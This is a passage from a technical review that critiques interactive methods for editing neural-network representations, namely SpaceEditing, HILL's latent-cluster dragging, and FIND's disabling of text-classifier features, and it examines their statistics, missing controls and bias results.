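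His explanation for the first round may be right, but he changed the length of training along with the edits. With about 400 training images and batches of 128, an epoch is only four updates, so the first round had about 32 updates and the second about 48. The second round also started from a network that had already gone through the first.

Most of the students reasoned much as the researcher had. Four of them saw that the "facing up" pictures formed the tightest cluster and were classified most accurately, and concluded that they should gather scattered pictures together. A fifth found the "left" and "right" pictures almost completely mixed and concentrated on those. The sixth, who knew something about visualization, pulled all four classes apart to see whether the network would learn such a distribution. After retraining, the network produced four distinct clusters for all six students,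 and each felt that it had learned their "knowledge".

Tight clusters probably do not mean that the network had learned anything particular to these users, since ordinary training on labels also gathers each class together, as Papyan and colleagues found. The edit loss adds to this effect for the pictures that the user moved. Tighter clusters and higher accuracy may also occur together because the class is easy to recognise, rather than because tightening a cluster raises accuracy.

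### How far the scores support the claims

Wei and colleagues report that editing "significantly" improved the network in all three studies. They show the results in pictures of the clusters, curves of micro-F1 (here the same as accuracy) over the epochs, and ROC curves, which plot how many members of a class the network correctly identifies against how many false positives it produces. The text gives no final scores to quantify the improvement and no statistical test.

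The test sets are also small. With 200 test images, each image changes accuracy by half a percentage point, and an accuracy of 80 per cent has a standard error of nearly three points. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) gives an example in which McNemar's test, a paired test, has about a 25 per cent chance of detecting an assumed difference between two classifiers on 500 test items, and nearly 80 per cent on 2,000. On 200 or 250 images it would reliably detect only quite large improvements. For head poses, the micro-F1 curve is an average over six users, which evens out differences between their edits, but the test set is still small.

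The design improves on the sketch experiment in one respect, by comparing the edited networks with networks retrained without edits. That comparison is fair only if both had the same amount of training, and Wei and colleagues do not say whether they did. The difference could be large in the waste study, where the edited network went through three rounds. To match it, the unedited network would need 8 epochs for the first round, 12 for the second, and however many the third took.

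It is also unclear which images the users moved. The preprint mentions "training sets of different difficulty" when reporting editing times, which suggests that participants worked on training images, as they should have. But a pre-trained ResNet18 can usually learn 400 training images almost perfectly, and the users found many mistakes to correct. Either Wei and colleagues stopped the first training early, in which case further training alone could have improved the results a lot, or some of the images came from outside the training set. If users moved test images, guided by a line on the screen pointing to the true class, the later test scores would partly measure how well the network had memorised the answers.

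Wei and colleagues also claim that editing lets a network "jump out of the local minimum area", meaning a set of weights that no small step can improve. This is plausible in principle because the edit loss changes the objective, so weights that had settled under the old one can start to move again. Showing that this happened here would require a network that had demonstrably stopped improving, and an unedited copy that stayed stuck when trained for just as long.

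### What an archaeologist can add

The bronzes are the best case for SpaceEditing. An ordinary label assigns each bronze to exactly one period, but styles changed gradually and many bronzes combine features of two. Wei and colleagues argue that forcing such a piece into one class introduces a bias, which a user can avoid by placing the piece between the two clusters. The archaeologist said that shape and decoration both matter for dating but are hard to consider together when sorting by hand, whereas a plane leaves room for pieces that share features with several groups.

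Other work from the same university supports the premise. For *Multi-Granularity Archaeological Dating of Chinese Bronze Dings* (2023), Zhou, Wei and colleagues assembled 3,690 images of dings, the cauldrons used in ancient China for cooking and ritual offerings. They found that each period has several shapes and each shape occurs in several periods, so no simple rule connects the two. Many published dates were disputed, and they rechecked every piece with three experts.

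The edit loss can capture little of this knowledge. Suppose the archaeologist finds a late Shang bronze among the early Western Zhou ones and drops it halfway between the two clusters. The system picks the nearest late Shang bronzes as the positive reference and the Western Zhou bronzes around the old position as the negative one. The loss then pushes the bronze away from Western Zhou and towards late Shang, and no term keeps it in the middle. The classification loss also keeps falling as the network assigns a higher probability to "late Shang". A label split between the periods, say 60 per cent late Shang and 40 per cent early Western Zhou, would express the archaeologist's judgement more directly.

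Users cannot overrule a date either. If the archaeologist thinks the recorded period is wrong and drags the bronze into another cluster, the system still pulls it towards neighbours with the recorded label. This is a serious limitation because experts in the field dispute so many dates.

His subgroups are more likely to influence the network. When he places an outlying bronze next to others of the same period and a similar shape, those become its reference and give the network a hint about resemblance that the label does not contain. This works only while the bronze is closer to its old neighbours from other periods than the margin allows. Once it is outside that margin, the edit loss is zero, whichever subgroup he chose.

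The hint is also one person's opinion. *AI Mobile Application for Archaeological Dating of Bronze Dings* (2024) notes that experts often date bronzes differently because they rely on personal knowledge. The study had only one archaeologist and one session, so it cannot separate the effect of expertise from what anyone would have achieved by following the pink boxes. A second participant with no knowledge of bronzes, using the same system for 45 minutes, would have allowed that comparison.

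Zhou and colleagues used a more laborious method to pursue the same goal. An archaeologist and eight assistants spent about eight months labelling the images with attributes, including 29 types of shape and 96 types of component, decoration and inscription. The network then learned to predict these attributes along with the period. Without the attributes, it assigned 77.1 per cent of the test images to the correct period out of 11. Training it to recognise shapes as a separate task lowered this to 75.5 per cent. Accuracy rose to 78.8 per cent only when the researchers used both kinds of attribute and added a graph of which shapes and decorations occur in which periods.

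## Reshaping the representation between training rounds: the HILL study

In the sketch tool by Wei and colleagues, a dot could move just because the projection had changed. Human in the Latent Loop (HILL) prevents this by fixing the projection early in training. Geissler and colleagues, based mainly at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), presented HILL at a 2025 conference on hybrid human–artificial intelligence. They tested it with 14 people and recorded what the participants said while they worked.

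### A map that stays fixed

HILL positions its dots using a few fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input. These layers turn each picture's feature vector into two coordinates. Geissler and colleagues freeze the layers' weights after the first epoch, so from then on a dot can move only if its feature vector changes. The frozen layers have the same advantages as the projection network in the ultrasound experiment, but they do not have to imitate t-SNE.

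The drawback is that the map was made when the network had barely begun to learn. By epoch 25, cars and trucks may differ along directions that the map compresses, so the two classes can overlap on the screen even though the network separates them.

The plotted feature vectors also come from the middle of the network, just after its convolutional layers. The network for CIFAR-10 photographs has four fully connected layers after this point, which can still separate classes that overlap here. A black outline marks a picture that the whole network misclassifies, but the error may arise in the later layers, which the edit loss does not affect.

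### Three quantities in place of individual points

Users can drag a single dot, or drag the coloured cross at the centre of a class and take the whole cluster along. HILL does not give the network a target for each dot. It reduces the user's arrangement to three quantities: the position of each class centre, the spread of each class around its centre, and the separation between classes. Write $c_k$ for the centre of class $k$, $s_k$ for its spread, $d_{jk}$ for the separation of classes $j$ and $k$, and mark the values in the user's arrangement with asterisks. A simple edit loss of this kind is

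$$L_{\text{human}} = \frac{1}{K}\left[\sum_k \lVert c_k - c_k^{*}\rVert^2 + \sum_k (s_k - s_k^{*})^2 + \sum_{j<k} (d_{jk} - d_{jk}^{*})^2\right].$$

The three quantities and the division by $K$, the number of pairwise comparisons, follow Geissler and colleagues. The squares are only for illustration. If each pair of classes counts once, $K$ is 45 for ten classes and 78 for 13.

Correcting a single dot barely changes such a summary. Suppose the truck class has 100 dots, and one of them, a misclassified truck, lies 10 units from the cluster's centre. Dragging it to the centre shifts the average position by 0.1 units and lowers the average distance from the centre by about as much. The network can match both numbers by moving the other 99 trucks very slightly and leaving the stray one where it is. Dragging the cross by 10 units, by contrast, shifts the centre by the full 10. If an archaeologist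 placed one bronze among others of a similar shape, as in the SpaceEditing study, the correction would have almost no effect on the network through this loss.

The full objective combines the edit loss with the ordinary cross-entropy loss and a term for scale:

$$L_{\text{global}} = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{CE}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{human}} + \lambda\,\lvert 1 - \text{scale}_{\text{model}}\rvert .$$

Geissler and colleagues set α, the weight of the edit, to 0.5 and λ, the weight of the scale term, to 0.1. In the ultrasound experiment, λ was the weight of the edit. The scale term discourages the network from matching an edit simply by enlarging its feature vectors. If a user moves all the clusters twice as far apart, the network could match the edit by roughly doubling every number in those vectors, but this would also double the spreads and leave the classes as hard to tell apart as before. With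 λ at 0.1, increasing the scale from 1 to 2 adds 0.1 to the loss.

### The person as teacher

Geissler and colleagues took the idea for this objective from knowledge distillation, in which a small network, the student, learns from both the labels and the outputs of a large network, the teacher. If the teacher gives a photograph of a truck probabilities of 0.7 for truck, 0.28 for car and 0.02 for ship, the student can learn that this truck looks a lot like a car, which it couldn't learn from the label "truck" alone. In HILL, the person is the teacher, and their arrangement on the screen replaces the large network's outputs.

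HILL's objective resembles that of training with a teacher network, but the guidance differs a good deal. A teacher network gives an answer for every training picture. A person using HILL on ten classes supplies 20 coordinates for the centres, ten spreads and 45 separations, and the separations add little if they are distances between centres. The teacher network can also already do the task. People can recognise a truck, but nobody knows from experience where trucks should lie in the middle of a convolutional network, or whether they should lie near cars.

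Geissler and colleagues describe an interface with dots coloured by class, centre crosses, black outlines and a legend, whereas SpaceEditing displays thumbnails. The participants also could not easily use what they saw in particular pictures, so they had the class names and the shapes of the clusters to guide them.

### Fourteen people and two networks

The participants were 27 years old on average and rated their experience with machine learning at 53 out of 100, with wide variation. Each worked on two networks in a randomized order. One classified CIFAR-10 photographs, and the other sorted PAMAP2 recordings, which come from sensors that people wore during everyday activities, into 13 classes. To keep the sessions under an hour, Geissler and colleagues had trained both networks for 25 epochs beforehand. They expected plenty of room for improvement on CIFAR-10 and less on PAMAP2, because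 sensor data are complex.

Participants could rearrange the dots at epochs 25, 30, 35 and 40. After each round of training, HILL showed them the new plot and validation scores. Geissler and colleagues explained the tool and asked participants to think aloud, but did not suggest a strategy or set a target.

| | CIFAR-10 | PAMAP2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the best participant's network | 87.3% | 75% |
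| Gain over training without edits | 1.6 points | about 2.2 points |
| Implied accuracy without edits | 85.7% | about 72.8% |

The first edit had the largest effect on both networks. Geissler and colleagues report that networks reached good accuracy sooner with HILL, and that even the worst participant's network beat the baseline network, which was trained without edits. The gain was larger on PAMAP2, where they had expected less improvement.

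These gains come from the best of 14 runs. Networks trained in the same way differ a little by chance, for example because the pictures come in a different order, and the best of 14 such runs lies on average about 1.7 standard deviations above their mean. The average gain would be a fairer estimate of what a new user can expect, but Geissler and colleagues give only the range. They also scored the networks on the same validation data whose results had guided the participants between rounds, which favours the edited runs.

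Chance alone is still a poor explanation. If HILL made no difference, the baseline would be just one more run among 15, so it would come last one time in 15 on each collection and one time in 225 on both. This assumes that the worst HILL runs were ahead of the baseline at the end of training. Geissler and colleagues write only that these runs were "still capable of outperforming the baseline", and the worst PAMAP2 run fluctuated over its last two rounds. The 1.6-point gain on CIFAR-10 is also well outside the error that comes from testing on a limited number of pictures. The standard error is about 0.3 points if the team used the collection's customary 10,000 held-out photographs.

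### What the participants tried

Most participants pulled stray dots towards the centre of their class. Many also moved whole clusters apart, often when they thought the network might confuse the classes. One said, "Let's get the airplane away from the bird." Some instead brought related classes together, with animals on one side and vehicles on the other. Participants commonly left a cluster alone if it already looked dense and well separated. A few changed strategy when their scores disappointed them, including one who had been separating similar classes and wondered what would happen "if I do the exact opposite".

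Separating and merging can be compatible. The participant who moved the airplane away from the bird also sorted animals from vehicles, and both moves fit a single arrangement. The participant who inverted the strategy made more clearly opposed edits, but made them to the same network in successive rounds, so their effects are hard to tell apart.

### Did intuition help, or did the extra loss?

Geissler and colleagues call the best runs strong evidence that human intuition can improve training. But the edited networks differed from the baseline in their training objective as well as in receiving human input, and the new objective may have helped regardless of what the person did.

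All fourteen participants beat the baseline, although their experience varied widely and they used several strategies. This would be surprising if success depended on a good arrangement, so it suggests that the gains came from the objective. But most participants tightened clusters, so they may all have made the same helpful change. If so, a program could do this instead, since tightening requires only the labels and the positions of the dots. The *ParaDime* experiment produced slight gains without human edits, which is another reason for caution about crediting the participants' edits.

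The size of the training steps may matter too. With α at 0.5, the cross-entropy loss counts half as much as in ordinary training. Under plain gradient descent, this halves the part of each step that comes from the labels, much like halving the learning rate at epoch 25. Lowering the learning rate late in training often raises accuracy quickly because the weights stop overshooting. That would fit the large effect of the first edit, but so would the simpler explanation that people dealt with the worst disorder first. Update rules such as Adam, which rescale their own steps, would cancel much of the reduction in step size, and Geissler and colleagues do not name the rule they used.

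Geissler and colleagues attribute the worst PAMAP2 run to a participant who changed strategy between rounds, which would suggest that the content of the person's edits affected the result. However, participants tended to change strategy because their scores were disappointing, so the poor scores may have caused the change.

Geissler and colleagues could distinguish between these explanations without recruiting anyone, by restarting from the networks at epoch 25 and having a program make the moves under the same loss.

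| Control | What the program does at each editing point | What it would mean if the control matched the participants |
|---|---|---|
| No moves | Keeps the current arrangement as the target | The altered objective accounts for the gain |
| Random moves | Shifts each class in a random direction, by distances like those the participants used | Almost any rearrangement helps |
| Shuffled moves | Repeats a participant's moves with the class names exchanged | Knowing which classes resemble each other added nothing |
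| Automatic tightening | Pulls every dot part of the way towards its class centre | A fixed rule can replace the person |

Random moves are the most important of these controls because they keep the loss and the disturbance but remove the judgement. If they lowered accuracy while the participants' moves raised it, that would be good evidence that intuition helped. Shuffled moves would be a stricter test of what people know about the classes, because the program would still tighten and separate clusters as much as the participant had. The baseline and each control would need perhaps a dozen runs to show how much accuracy varies by chance, and the team should score all of them on pictures not used in the editing.

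HILL's sidebar lets users change the weights in the loss, and Geissler and colleagues do not report whether any participants did so. If some did, part of their gain may have come from tuning a hyperparameter.

It would also help to know whether the networks adopted the arrangements at all. In the group's concept paper of the previous year, Geißler, Zhou and Lukowicz (2024), in *Strategies and Challenges of Efficient White-Box Training for Human Activity Recognition*, had planned to measure this kind of thing. One of their measures was the silhouette score, which compares a point's average distance $a$ to its own class with its average distance $b$ to the nearest other class:

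$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}.$$

On the silhouette score, a point twice as far from the nearest other class as from its own scores 0.5, and a point closer to the other class scores below zero. The researchers planned to measure this score, energy use and the time users needed, but the HILL paper reports none of them. It shows how the representation responds with a single example, and its claim that HILL saves computation rests on the accuracy curves, without accounting for the hours people spent at the screen.

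### Usability, trust and bias

Participants found HILL easy to use. Their answers to a short usability questionnaire convert to 72 out of 100 on a common scale, which Geissler and colleagues class as good. Their scores on a standard workload questionnaire averaged 36 out of 120. They reported very little physical effort or time pressure, and less frustration with PAMAP2 than with CIFAR-10.

Participants also answered seven further questions about the experience on a scale from 0 (strong disagreement) to 100 (strong agreement). They mostly denied that the system had distracted them (average 13) or biased them (average 23). The standard deviation for bias was 28, larger than the average, so at least a few people must have given much higher ratings.

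That question concerns the system's influence on the user, but Geissler and colleagues worry mainly about a user's preconceptions entering the network. A low rating is no reassurance about that risk. People are also poor judges of their own biases, which Geissler and colleagues describe as often unconscious.

On the other five questions, participants whose edits had raised accuracy tended to trust their network more and to report that they understood the plot and the network's weaknesses. Those whose edits had failed were less positive. These ratings are weak evidence of whether people had read the plot correctly, because someone whose network improved due to the altered objective would also have felt that the strategy had worked.

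The interviews were mostly favourable. One participant said, "It's not so much a black box anymore," but also, "The system is easy to use, but I'm obviously doing something wrong." Another had tried several approaches to find out whether the tool affected training at all, and concluded that it had worked somewhat on one task and "really not" on the other. Every edited network reportedly beat the baseline, so this participant's must have too, but participants saw how their scores changed from round to round and had no unedited network for comparison. Geissler and colleagues suggest showing the representation before and after each edit and pointing out which changes had helped, which would require training runs without those changes.

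### Guidance and manipulation

Geissler and colleagues distinguish between guiding a network and manipulating it. They define guidance as a subtle influence that gives the network a direction without dictating what it learns. Manipulation would turn the network into an extension of one person's biases. They argue that HILL counts as guidance because it does not change the data, adds the user's arrangement only as a term in the loss, and shows validation scores as a check.

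The difference in the formula is one of degree, because α can take any value from 0 to 1. Geissler and colleagues chose 0.5 to "maximize the human guidance" while still training a classifier, which is hard to reconcile with a subtle influence. The reduction to class centres, spreads and separations probably offers more protection, because a user's opinion about a single picture has little effect, whether it is odd or correct.

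The HILL study also argues that working on the representation is less prone to overfitting to human biases than changing the training data, and it cites its accuracy results as evidence. But it tested no method that changes the data, and no participant tried to mislead the network. A direct test would be to ask some users for deliberately bad arrangements, such as piling cats on top of trucks, and measure how much accuracy falls as α rises.

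The HILL study's main example of useful intuition is that people know birds and planes are both connected with the sky, and may group or separate them for that reason. Suppose the network confuses the two because it relies on blue backgrounds, a spurious signal. By dragging the clusters apart, a user can tell the network to increase the distance between them, but not to ignore the sky. The network may learn to use wings and feathers, or it may find another background pattern that differs between the two classes.

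### Related work in 2026

*Drag, Infer, Reproject* (2026), a paper on sorting images into clusters, similarly criticizes tools that learn from dragging, including those for editing an image network's latent space, for leaving the user's criterion implicit in the updated model. Its title points to a remedy, in which a language model infers the criterion from the user's moves. For the birds and planes, a stated criterion such as "ignore the background" would at least let the user check whether the system had inferred the right one. The paper also objects that such tools cannot extend the user's intent to images the user has not moved. That objection is too strong for HILL, where every image passes through the same retrained weights, though the result may not be what the user intended.

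Another group at DFKI lets people work in the representation without moving any points. *Visualizing and Interacting with Model Representation Space for Human-Centric Active Learning* (Saghir, Gouvea and Sonntag, 2026) presents a tool for active learning, in which a program normally selects the examples that a person should label next. According to DFKI's *Demo Video*, users explore a plot in which each dot is a sound recording, listen to the recordings, label some and help choose which to label next. The network then retrains on the new labels and the plot changes. The users' labels give the network new information, whereas HILL's participants rearranged examples that already had labels.

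In a pilot study, Saghir and colleagues found that giving users more say led to performance comparable to that of standard methods. Ecologists use the group's labelling software to find events of interest in recordings from the wild. According to DFKI, the group next plans to study how these experts' strategies change as they move from answering the program's requests to choosing recordings themselves.

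## Switching off hidden features in text classifiers: the FIND experiments

A person using HILL can drag the birds away from the planes but cannot tell the network to ignore the sky. Disabling a hidden feature comes closer to this, because it stops the final layer from using whatever the feature detects. Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020), at Imperial College London, tried this on text classifiers in *FIND* ("Feature Investigation aNd Disabling"). People look at a picture of each hidden feature and say which class it suits, and the system disables the features whose use by the network doesn't match their answers.

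### Thirty features as word clouds

The classifiers are small convolutional networks. Each takes the first 150 words of a text and replaces every word with 300 numbers from a fixed table, in which words with similar uses have similar numbers. It then slides 30 filters along the text, ten each for phrases of two, three and four words. Each filter scores every phrase of its length, and the network keeps only that filter's highest score, or zero if no score is positive. The 30 resulting scores form the feature vector.

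Each score comes from a single phrase, so its source is easy to find. For every feature, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues collected the phrases that produced its scores across all the training texts and drew them as a word cloud, with higher-scoring phrases in larger type. One cloud contained "love love", "love my" and "loves his".

A feature's word cloud shows what it detects, and its weights in the final layer show how it affects the prediction. With two classes, only the difference between a feature's two weights matters, because softmax depends only on differences between scores. One feature in a classifier of restaurant reviews had a weight of 0.209 for "positive" and 0.385 for "negative", so it counted as evidence of a negative review. Some people who saw its word cloud thought it suggested a positive one.

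In the main experiments, ten workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk assigned each word cloud to one of the two classes or answered "it could be either". If the majority did not pick the class that the weights favoured, the system disabled the feature. The workers never saw individual predictions, because correcting predictions one by one can make the network worse overall.

### Masking a feature and retraining the final layer

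Write $f$ for the feature vector, $W$ for the final layer's weights, with one row per class and one column per feature, and $b$ for a constant added to each class's score. The edited network computes

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\big((W \odot Q)\,f + b\big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries and $Q$ is a mask that starts out full of ones. Disabling a feature sets its column in $Q$ to zero, which removes its influence on every class.

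As an example, suppose a made-up network with three features sorts biographies into surgeons and nurses. The features respond to phrases about operations, to phrases with "she" or "her", and to phrases about nursing. With $b = 0$, let

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1.5 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Q = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

with surgeons in the top row. A female surgeon's biography yields $f = (1, 2, 0)$. Without the mask, "surgeon" scores 2 and "nurse" scores 3, and the network answers "nurse" with a probability of 0.73. With the mask the scores are 2 and 0, and it answers "surgeon" with a probability of 0.88.

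The mask can also introduce mistakes. A female nurse whose biography says little about nursing might have feature values of (0.5, 2, 0.4). The original network gives her scores of 1 for "surgeon" and 3.8 for "nurse". With the mask, the "nurse" score drops to 0.8, below "surgeon", and the prediction becomes wrong. Because the original network relied on "she", it had not learned a large weight for the nursing phrases. If retraining raises that weight from 2 to 3, the "nurse" score rises to 1.2 and the prediction is correct again.

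FIND therefore retrains the final layer on the original training texts and keeps the filters and the mask fixed. For two classes, the final layer has only 62 adjustable numbers, compared with 27,030 in the filters. If the filters were retrained too, one of the remaining filters could learn to detect the phrases that people had just ruled out.

It also matters that the mask uses zeros rather than small numbers. *NeuronTune* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) used nearly the same method but selected the features with a statistic. One task was to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where gender is a spurious signal. Accuracy on the group the network handled worst was 73.0 per cent with the suspect features left alone, 71.5 per cent when they were multiplied by 0.2, and 87.3 per cent when they were set to zero. This is probably because retraining can undo a factor of 0.2 by making the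 weights five times larger, but no weight can restore a feature that is always zero.

### Whether people can read the clouds

People who misread the word clouds will disable the wrong features, so Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues first tested whether people read the clouds correctly. They trained the networks for this test on very little data so that some features would be good and others poor. One set of networks classified Yelp restaurant reviews as positive or negative, after training on 500 examples. The other sorted Amazon reviews into four product categories, after training on 100.

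Workers rated how well each cloud suited a class, and a feature scored highly if their answers matched the network's use of it. For Yelp, the scale ran from −2 to 2. The researchers ranked the 30 features by average score, divided them into three groups of ten, and disabled one or two groups at a time. The table gives macro F1, which counts every class equally regardless of size, averaged over three networks.

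| Features disabled | Yelp | Amazon products |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.732 | 0.829 |
| Top ten | 0.676 | 0.744 |
| Middle ten | 0.710 | 0.785 |
| Bottom ten | 0.743 | 0.821 |
| Top and middle ten | 0.599 | 0.556 |

Disabling the highest-rated features did the most damage on both collections, and disabling the lowest-rated ones did the least. If the ratings were unrelated to usefulness, the three groups would fall into this order on both collections only one time in 36. This is decent evidence that the workers understood what the features detect. The researchers did not try an automatic ranking, such as one based on the size of each feature's weights, so the result doesn't show that people were necessary.

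The improvement on Yelp from disabling the bottom ten features is less certain. The reported macro F1 rose by 0.011 and accuracy rose from 0.720 to 0.742, but scores varied by about 0.04 between the three networks. On the Amazon reviews, even the lowest-rated features were somewhat useful.

### Gender in biographies and in abusive posts

The second experiment used real biographies of surgeons and nurses. Most of the surgeons were men and most of the nurses women, so a network trained on them tends to misclassify female surgeons and male nurses. To measure this, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues compared error rates between the sexes. With "nurse" as the positive class, a false positive is a surgeon whom the network labels a nurse. The false-positive gap adds up how far each sex's rate lies from the overall rate:

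$$\lvert \mathrm{FPR} - \mathrm{FPR}_{\text{male}}\rvert + \lvert \mathrm{FPR} - \mathrm{FPR}_{\text{female}}\rvert .$$

Suppose the network labels 5 per cent of all surgeons as nurses, with rates of 2 per cent for men and 20 per cent for women. The gap is 0.03 + 0.15 = 0.18. The false-negative gap is the same sum for nurses labelled as surgeons.

Workers were told not to treat gender words as a sign of either occupation. Their votes disabled about 11 of the 30 features, and both gaps shrank. The researchers then noticed that some of the remaining features detected phrases such as "his surgical expertise" and "she supervises nursing students". These features had stayed because most workers had matched their word clouds to the right occupation. One annotator went through the clouds again under a stricter rule and disabled every feature with any gender word in its prominent phrases.

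The researchers repeated both steps on a collection of posts labelled as abusive or not abusive. Networks trained on this collection tend to classify harmless posts about women as abusive.

| Network | Features disabled | False-positive gap | False-negative gap | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, original | 0 | 0.250 | 0.338 | 0.950 |
| Biographies, crowd | 11.33 | 0.163 | 0.149 | 0.934 |
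| Biographies, stricter rule | 12 | 0.118 | 0.085 | 0.933 |
| Abusive posts, original | 0 | 0.232 | 0.212 | 0.783 |
| Abusive posts, crowd | 12 | 0.303 | 0.220 | 0.770 |
| Abusive posts, stricter rule | 18 | 0.205 | 0.184 | 0.743 |

On the biographies, the stricter rule disabled only slightly more features than the crowd had, but it cut the false-negative gap by almost half again, so the choice of features evidently mattered more than their number.

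In the abusive-post experiment, the crowd's choices made the bias worse. Many features detected phrases that were both abusive and about women, such as "these girls are terrible". Workers reasonably called these phrases abusive, so the features were kept. With 12 other features switched off, retraining probably shifted more weight onto them. The stricter rule brought both gaps below their original values, but only by about as much as the scores varied between networks, and it lowered F1 by four points. Most of that loss was on the abusive posts, where F1 dropped from 0.682 to 0.614.

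The stricter rule also requires little skill in reading word clouds. A program could search the winning phrases for the 37 gender words the researchers had already listed to sort the test texts by sex. A person still has to decide that gender should not count, since the labels don't contain that information.

### Newsgroup posts and web pages

The third experiment tested whether people could remove signals that fail outside the training data. The networks learned to distinguish posts about Christianity from posts about atheism in 20 Newsgroups, an old collection of online discussions. The names of frequent contributors often reveal a post's class. The word clouds for atheism included "Keith", "Gregg" and "Schneider".

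Workers' votes disabled about 14 of the 30 features. Macro F1 on held-out newsgroup posts fell from 0.853 to 0.828. On 1,819 web pages about the same two subjects, none of them in the training data, F1 rose from 0.731 to 0.799. The standard error for that many pages is about one point, so sampling error is unlikely to explain a gain of nearly seven points.

*Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models*, a survey by Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021), describes an earlier system for cleaning up classifiers of this collection. Crowd workers picked out irrelevant words in explanations of ten predictions, and the system removed those words from the training texts and retrained the classifier, which generalised better after each of three rounds. The survey found no study that had tested which way of applying such feedback suits which task, so it is unclear whether disabling features is better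 than deleting words.

FIND helped much less when the fault was less obvious. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues also trained networks to judge reviews of clothes and tested them on reviews of other products. The crowd disabled six features, including one that responded to "my … year old", as in "my 3 year old son loves this". Such phrases often occur in positive reviews but don't make them positive. F1 fell from 0.862 to 0.856 on clothes and rose from 0.695 to 0.701 on music. Most features were already relevant, which left little to correct.

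### Why a correct edit can lower the usual score

Researchers usually score a classifier on held-out texts from the same collection as the training texts, which is called in-distribution testing. The same people wrote the posts in both parts of the newsgroup collection, so Keith's name predicts atheism in the test posts too. Disabling the feature that detects his name removes useful information and lowers the score on those posts. Out-of-distribution tests use texts from other sources, such as web pages by other people, where the name does not predict the subject.

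This explains the loss on newsgroup posts but not the gain on web pages, where the feature is useless. One reason for the gain is that a useless feature can still respond to other names or similar phrases and push the answer in an arbitrary direction. Another is that the feature slows the growth of the weights on useful features during training. For a post about atheism, the derivative of the loss with respect to the weight on a feature $f_i$ is $(p - 1)\,f_i$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to "atheism". If the name alone has already raised $p$ to 0.95, the derivative for a feature that detects "atheists" with a value of 1 is −0.05. Without the name, $p$ might be 0.6 and the derivative −0.4, so the weight on "atheists" grows eight times as fast.

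Whether the edit is worthwhile depends on where people will use the classifier. If we treat F1 as though it averaged across collections, the loss of 0.025 on newsgroup posts and the gain of 0.068 on web pages cancel out when about 27 per cent of the texts are web pages. Someone sorting only posts from the same newsgroups, by the same contributors, would do better to leave the names in.

Other researchers have found the same trade-off in larger networks. When Zheng and colleagues used their method to classify toxic comments, average accuracy fell from 92.6 to 89.2 per cent, while accuracy on the worst-classified group rose from 57.4 to 82.4 per cent. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) reports that as the additional training of two image-and-text models covered more kinds of misleading signal, the models got better at pictures with misleading signals and worse at ordinary ones. In *ID and OOD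 Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022), Teney, Oh and colleagues conclude that anyone who selects networks by in-distribution score will sometimes discard the ones that perform best on new data.

However, a lower score does not prove that an edit was right. The crowd's edit of the abusive-language network lowered F1 and also increased the bias. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues could tell good edits from bad ones because they had the web pages and the separate error rates for men and women. A user without such data must rely on the word clouds and their own judgement.

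Their comparison also lacks a control network whose final layer was retrained with every feature still on. This could matter, because in Zheng and colleagues' toxic-comment experiment, retraining with balanced classes alone brought the worst group to 81.5 per cent, and disabling features added less than one point. On the celebrity photographs, disabling features added 29 points. FIND's retraining used the same texts as before, with no reported class balancing, so retraining alone probably accounts for little of the gain on the web pages.

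### What counts as irrelevant

Zheng and colleagues use a statistic to choose which features to disable, without human judgement. For each class, they subtract a feature's median value on correctly classified examples from its median value on misclassified ones. If the result is positive, the feature tends to be stronger when the network is wrong, and they disable it. This can work only if the available data contain errors that reveal the feature. A person, by contrast, can see that "Keith" has nothing to do with atheism even if every post by Keith in the collection is about atheism.

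People don't always agree on what is irrelevant, though. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) examined classifiers that recognise machine-written peer reviews almost perfectly. One influential feature responded to double colons after bold section headings, which occurred in 11 human reviews and more than 54,000 written by GPT-4o. This pattern is good evidence if a model formats its text this way everywhere, even though it looks like an accident of formatting. Dugan and colleagues let whoever is responsible for the detector decide whether such features are relevant.

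Disabling a feature completely may also be unnecessary. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) found that spurious features sometimes correct mistakes that relevant features make, and advises against removing them all without examining each class. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) describes a milder edit for image classifiers. People mark a component as spurious for a class, and the program removes the component's contribution only when it raises that class's score. The component can still lower the score, whereas FIND's mask removes both effects.

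### Mixed features, other networks and human effort

FIND's most serious limit, illustrated by the phrases "his surgical expertise" and "these girls are terrible", is that when one feature detects both a useful pattern and a harmful one, the user has to keep both or lose both. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) found such mixed features in an image classifier, alongside purely spurious and purely relevant ones. The problem may be worse in newer networks. *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (2023) reports that keeping only the 50 features least related to the background greatly improved the results of ResNet-50, an older image network, on the group it handled worst. The same procedure made results worse in the newer DINOv2, most likely because few of its features were purely spurious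 or purely relevant. Sparse autoencoders are one attempt to split mixed features into narrower ones.

Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues also repeated the reading test on recurrent networks, which process a text word by word and carry information along. Each feature needed two word clouds, one for words that raised its value and one for words that lowered it. On Yelp, disabling the ten highest-rated features lowered F1 by only 0.001, while disabling the middle ten lowered it by 0.014. The researchers suspect that the word clouds described these features badly. A three-word phrase shows the entire input of a filter that spans three words, but a list of single words doesn't show how a recurrent feature can depend on words far apart. Even with 20 of the 30 features disabled, F1 on Yelp fell by less than four points, which suggests that the features duplicate one another. If so, disabling one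 that carries information about gender may achieve little, because others carry it too.

The human work grows with the number of features. A network with 30 features needs 300 judgements, ten for each feature's word cloud. BERT-base, a widely used language model in 2020, has 768 features before its final layer and would need 7,680. For such models, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suggest disabling attention heads, which are larger components that control which words influence one another.

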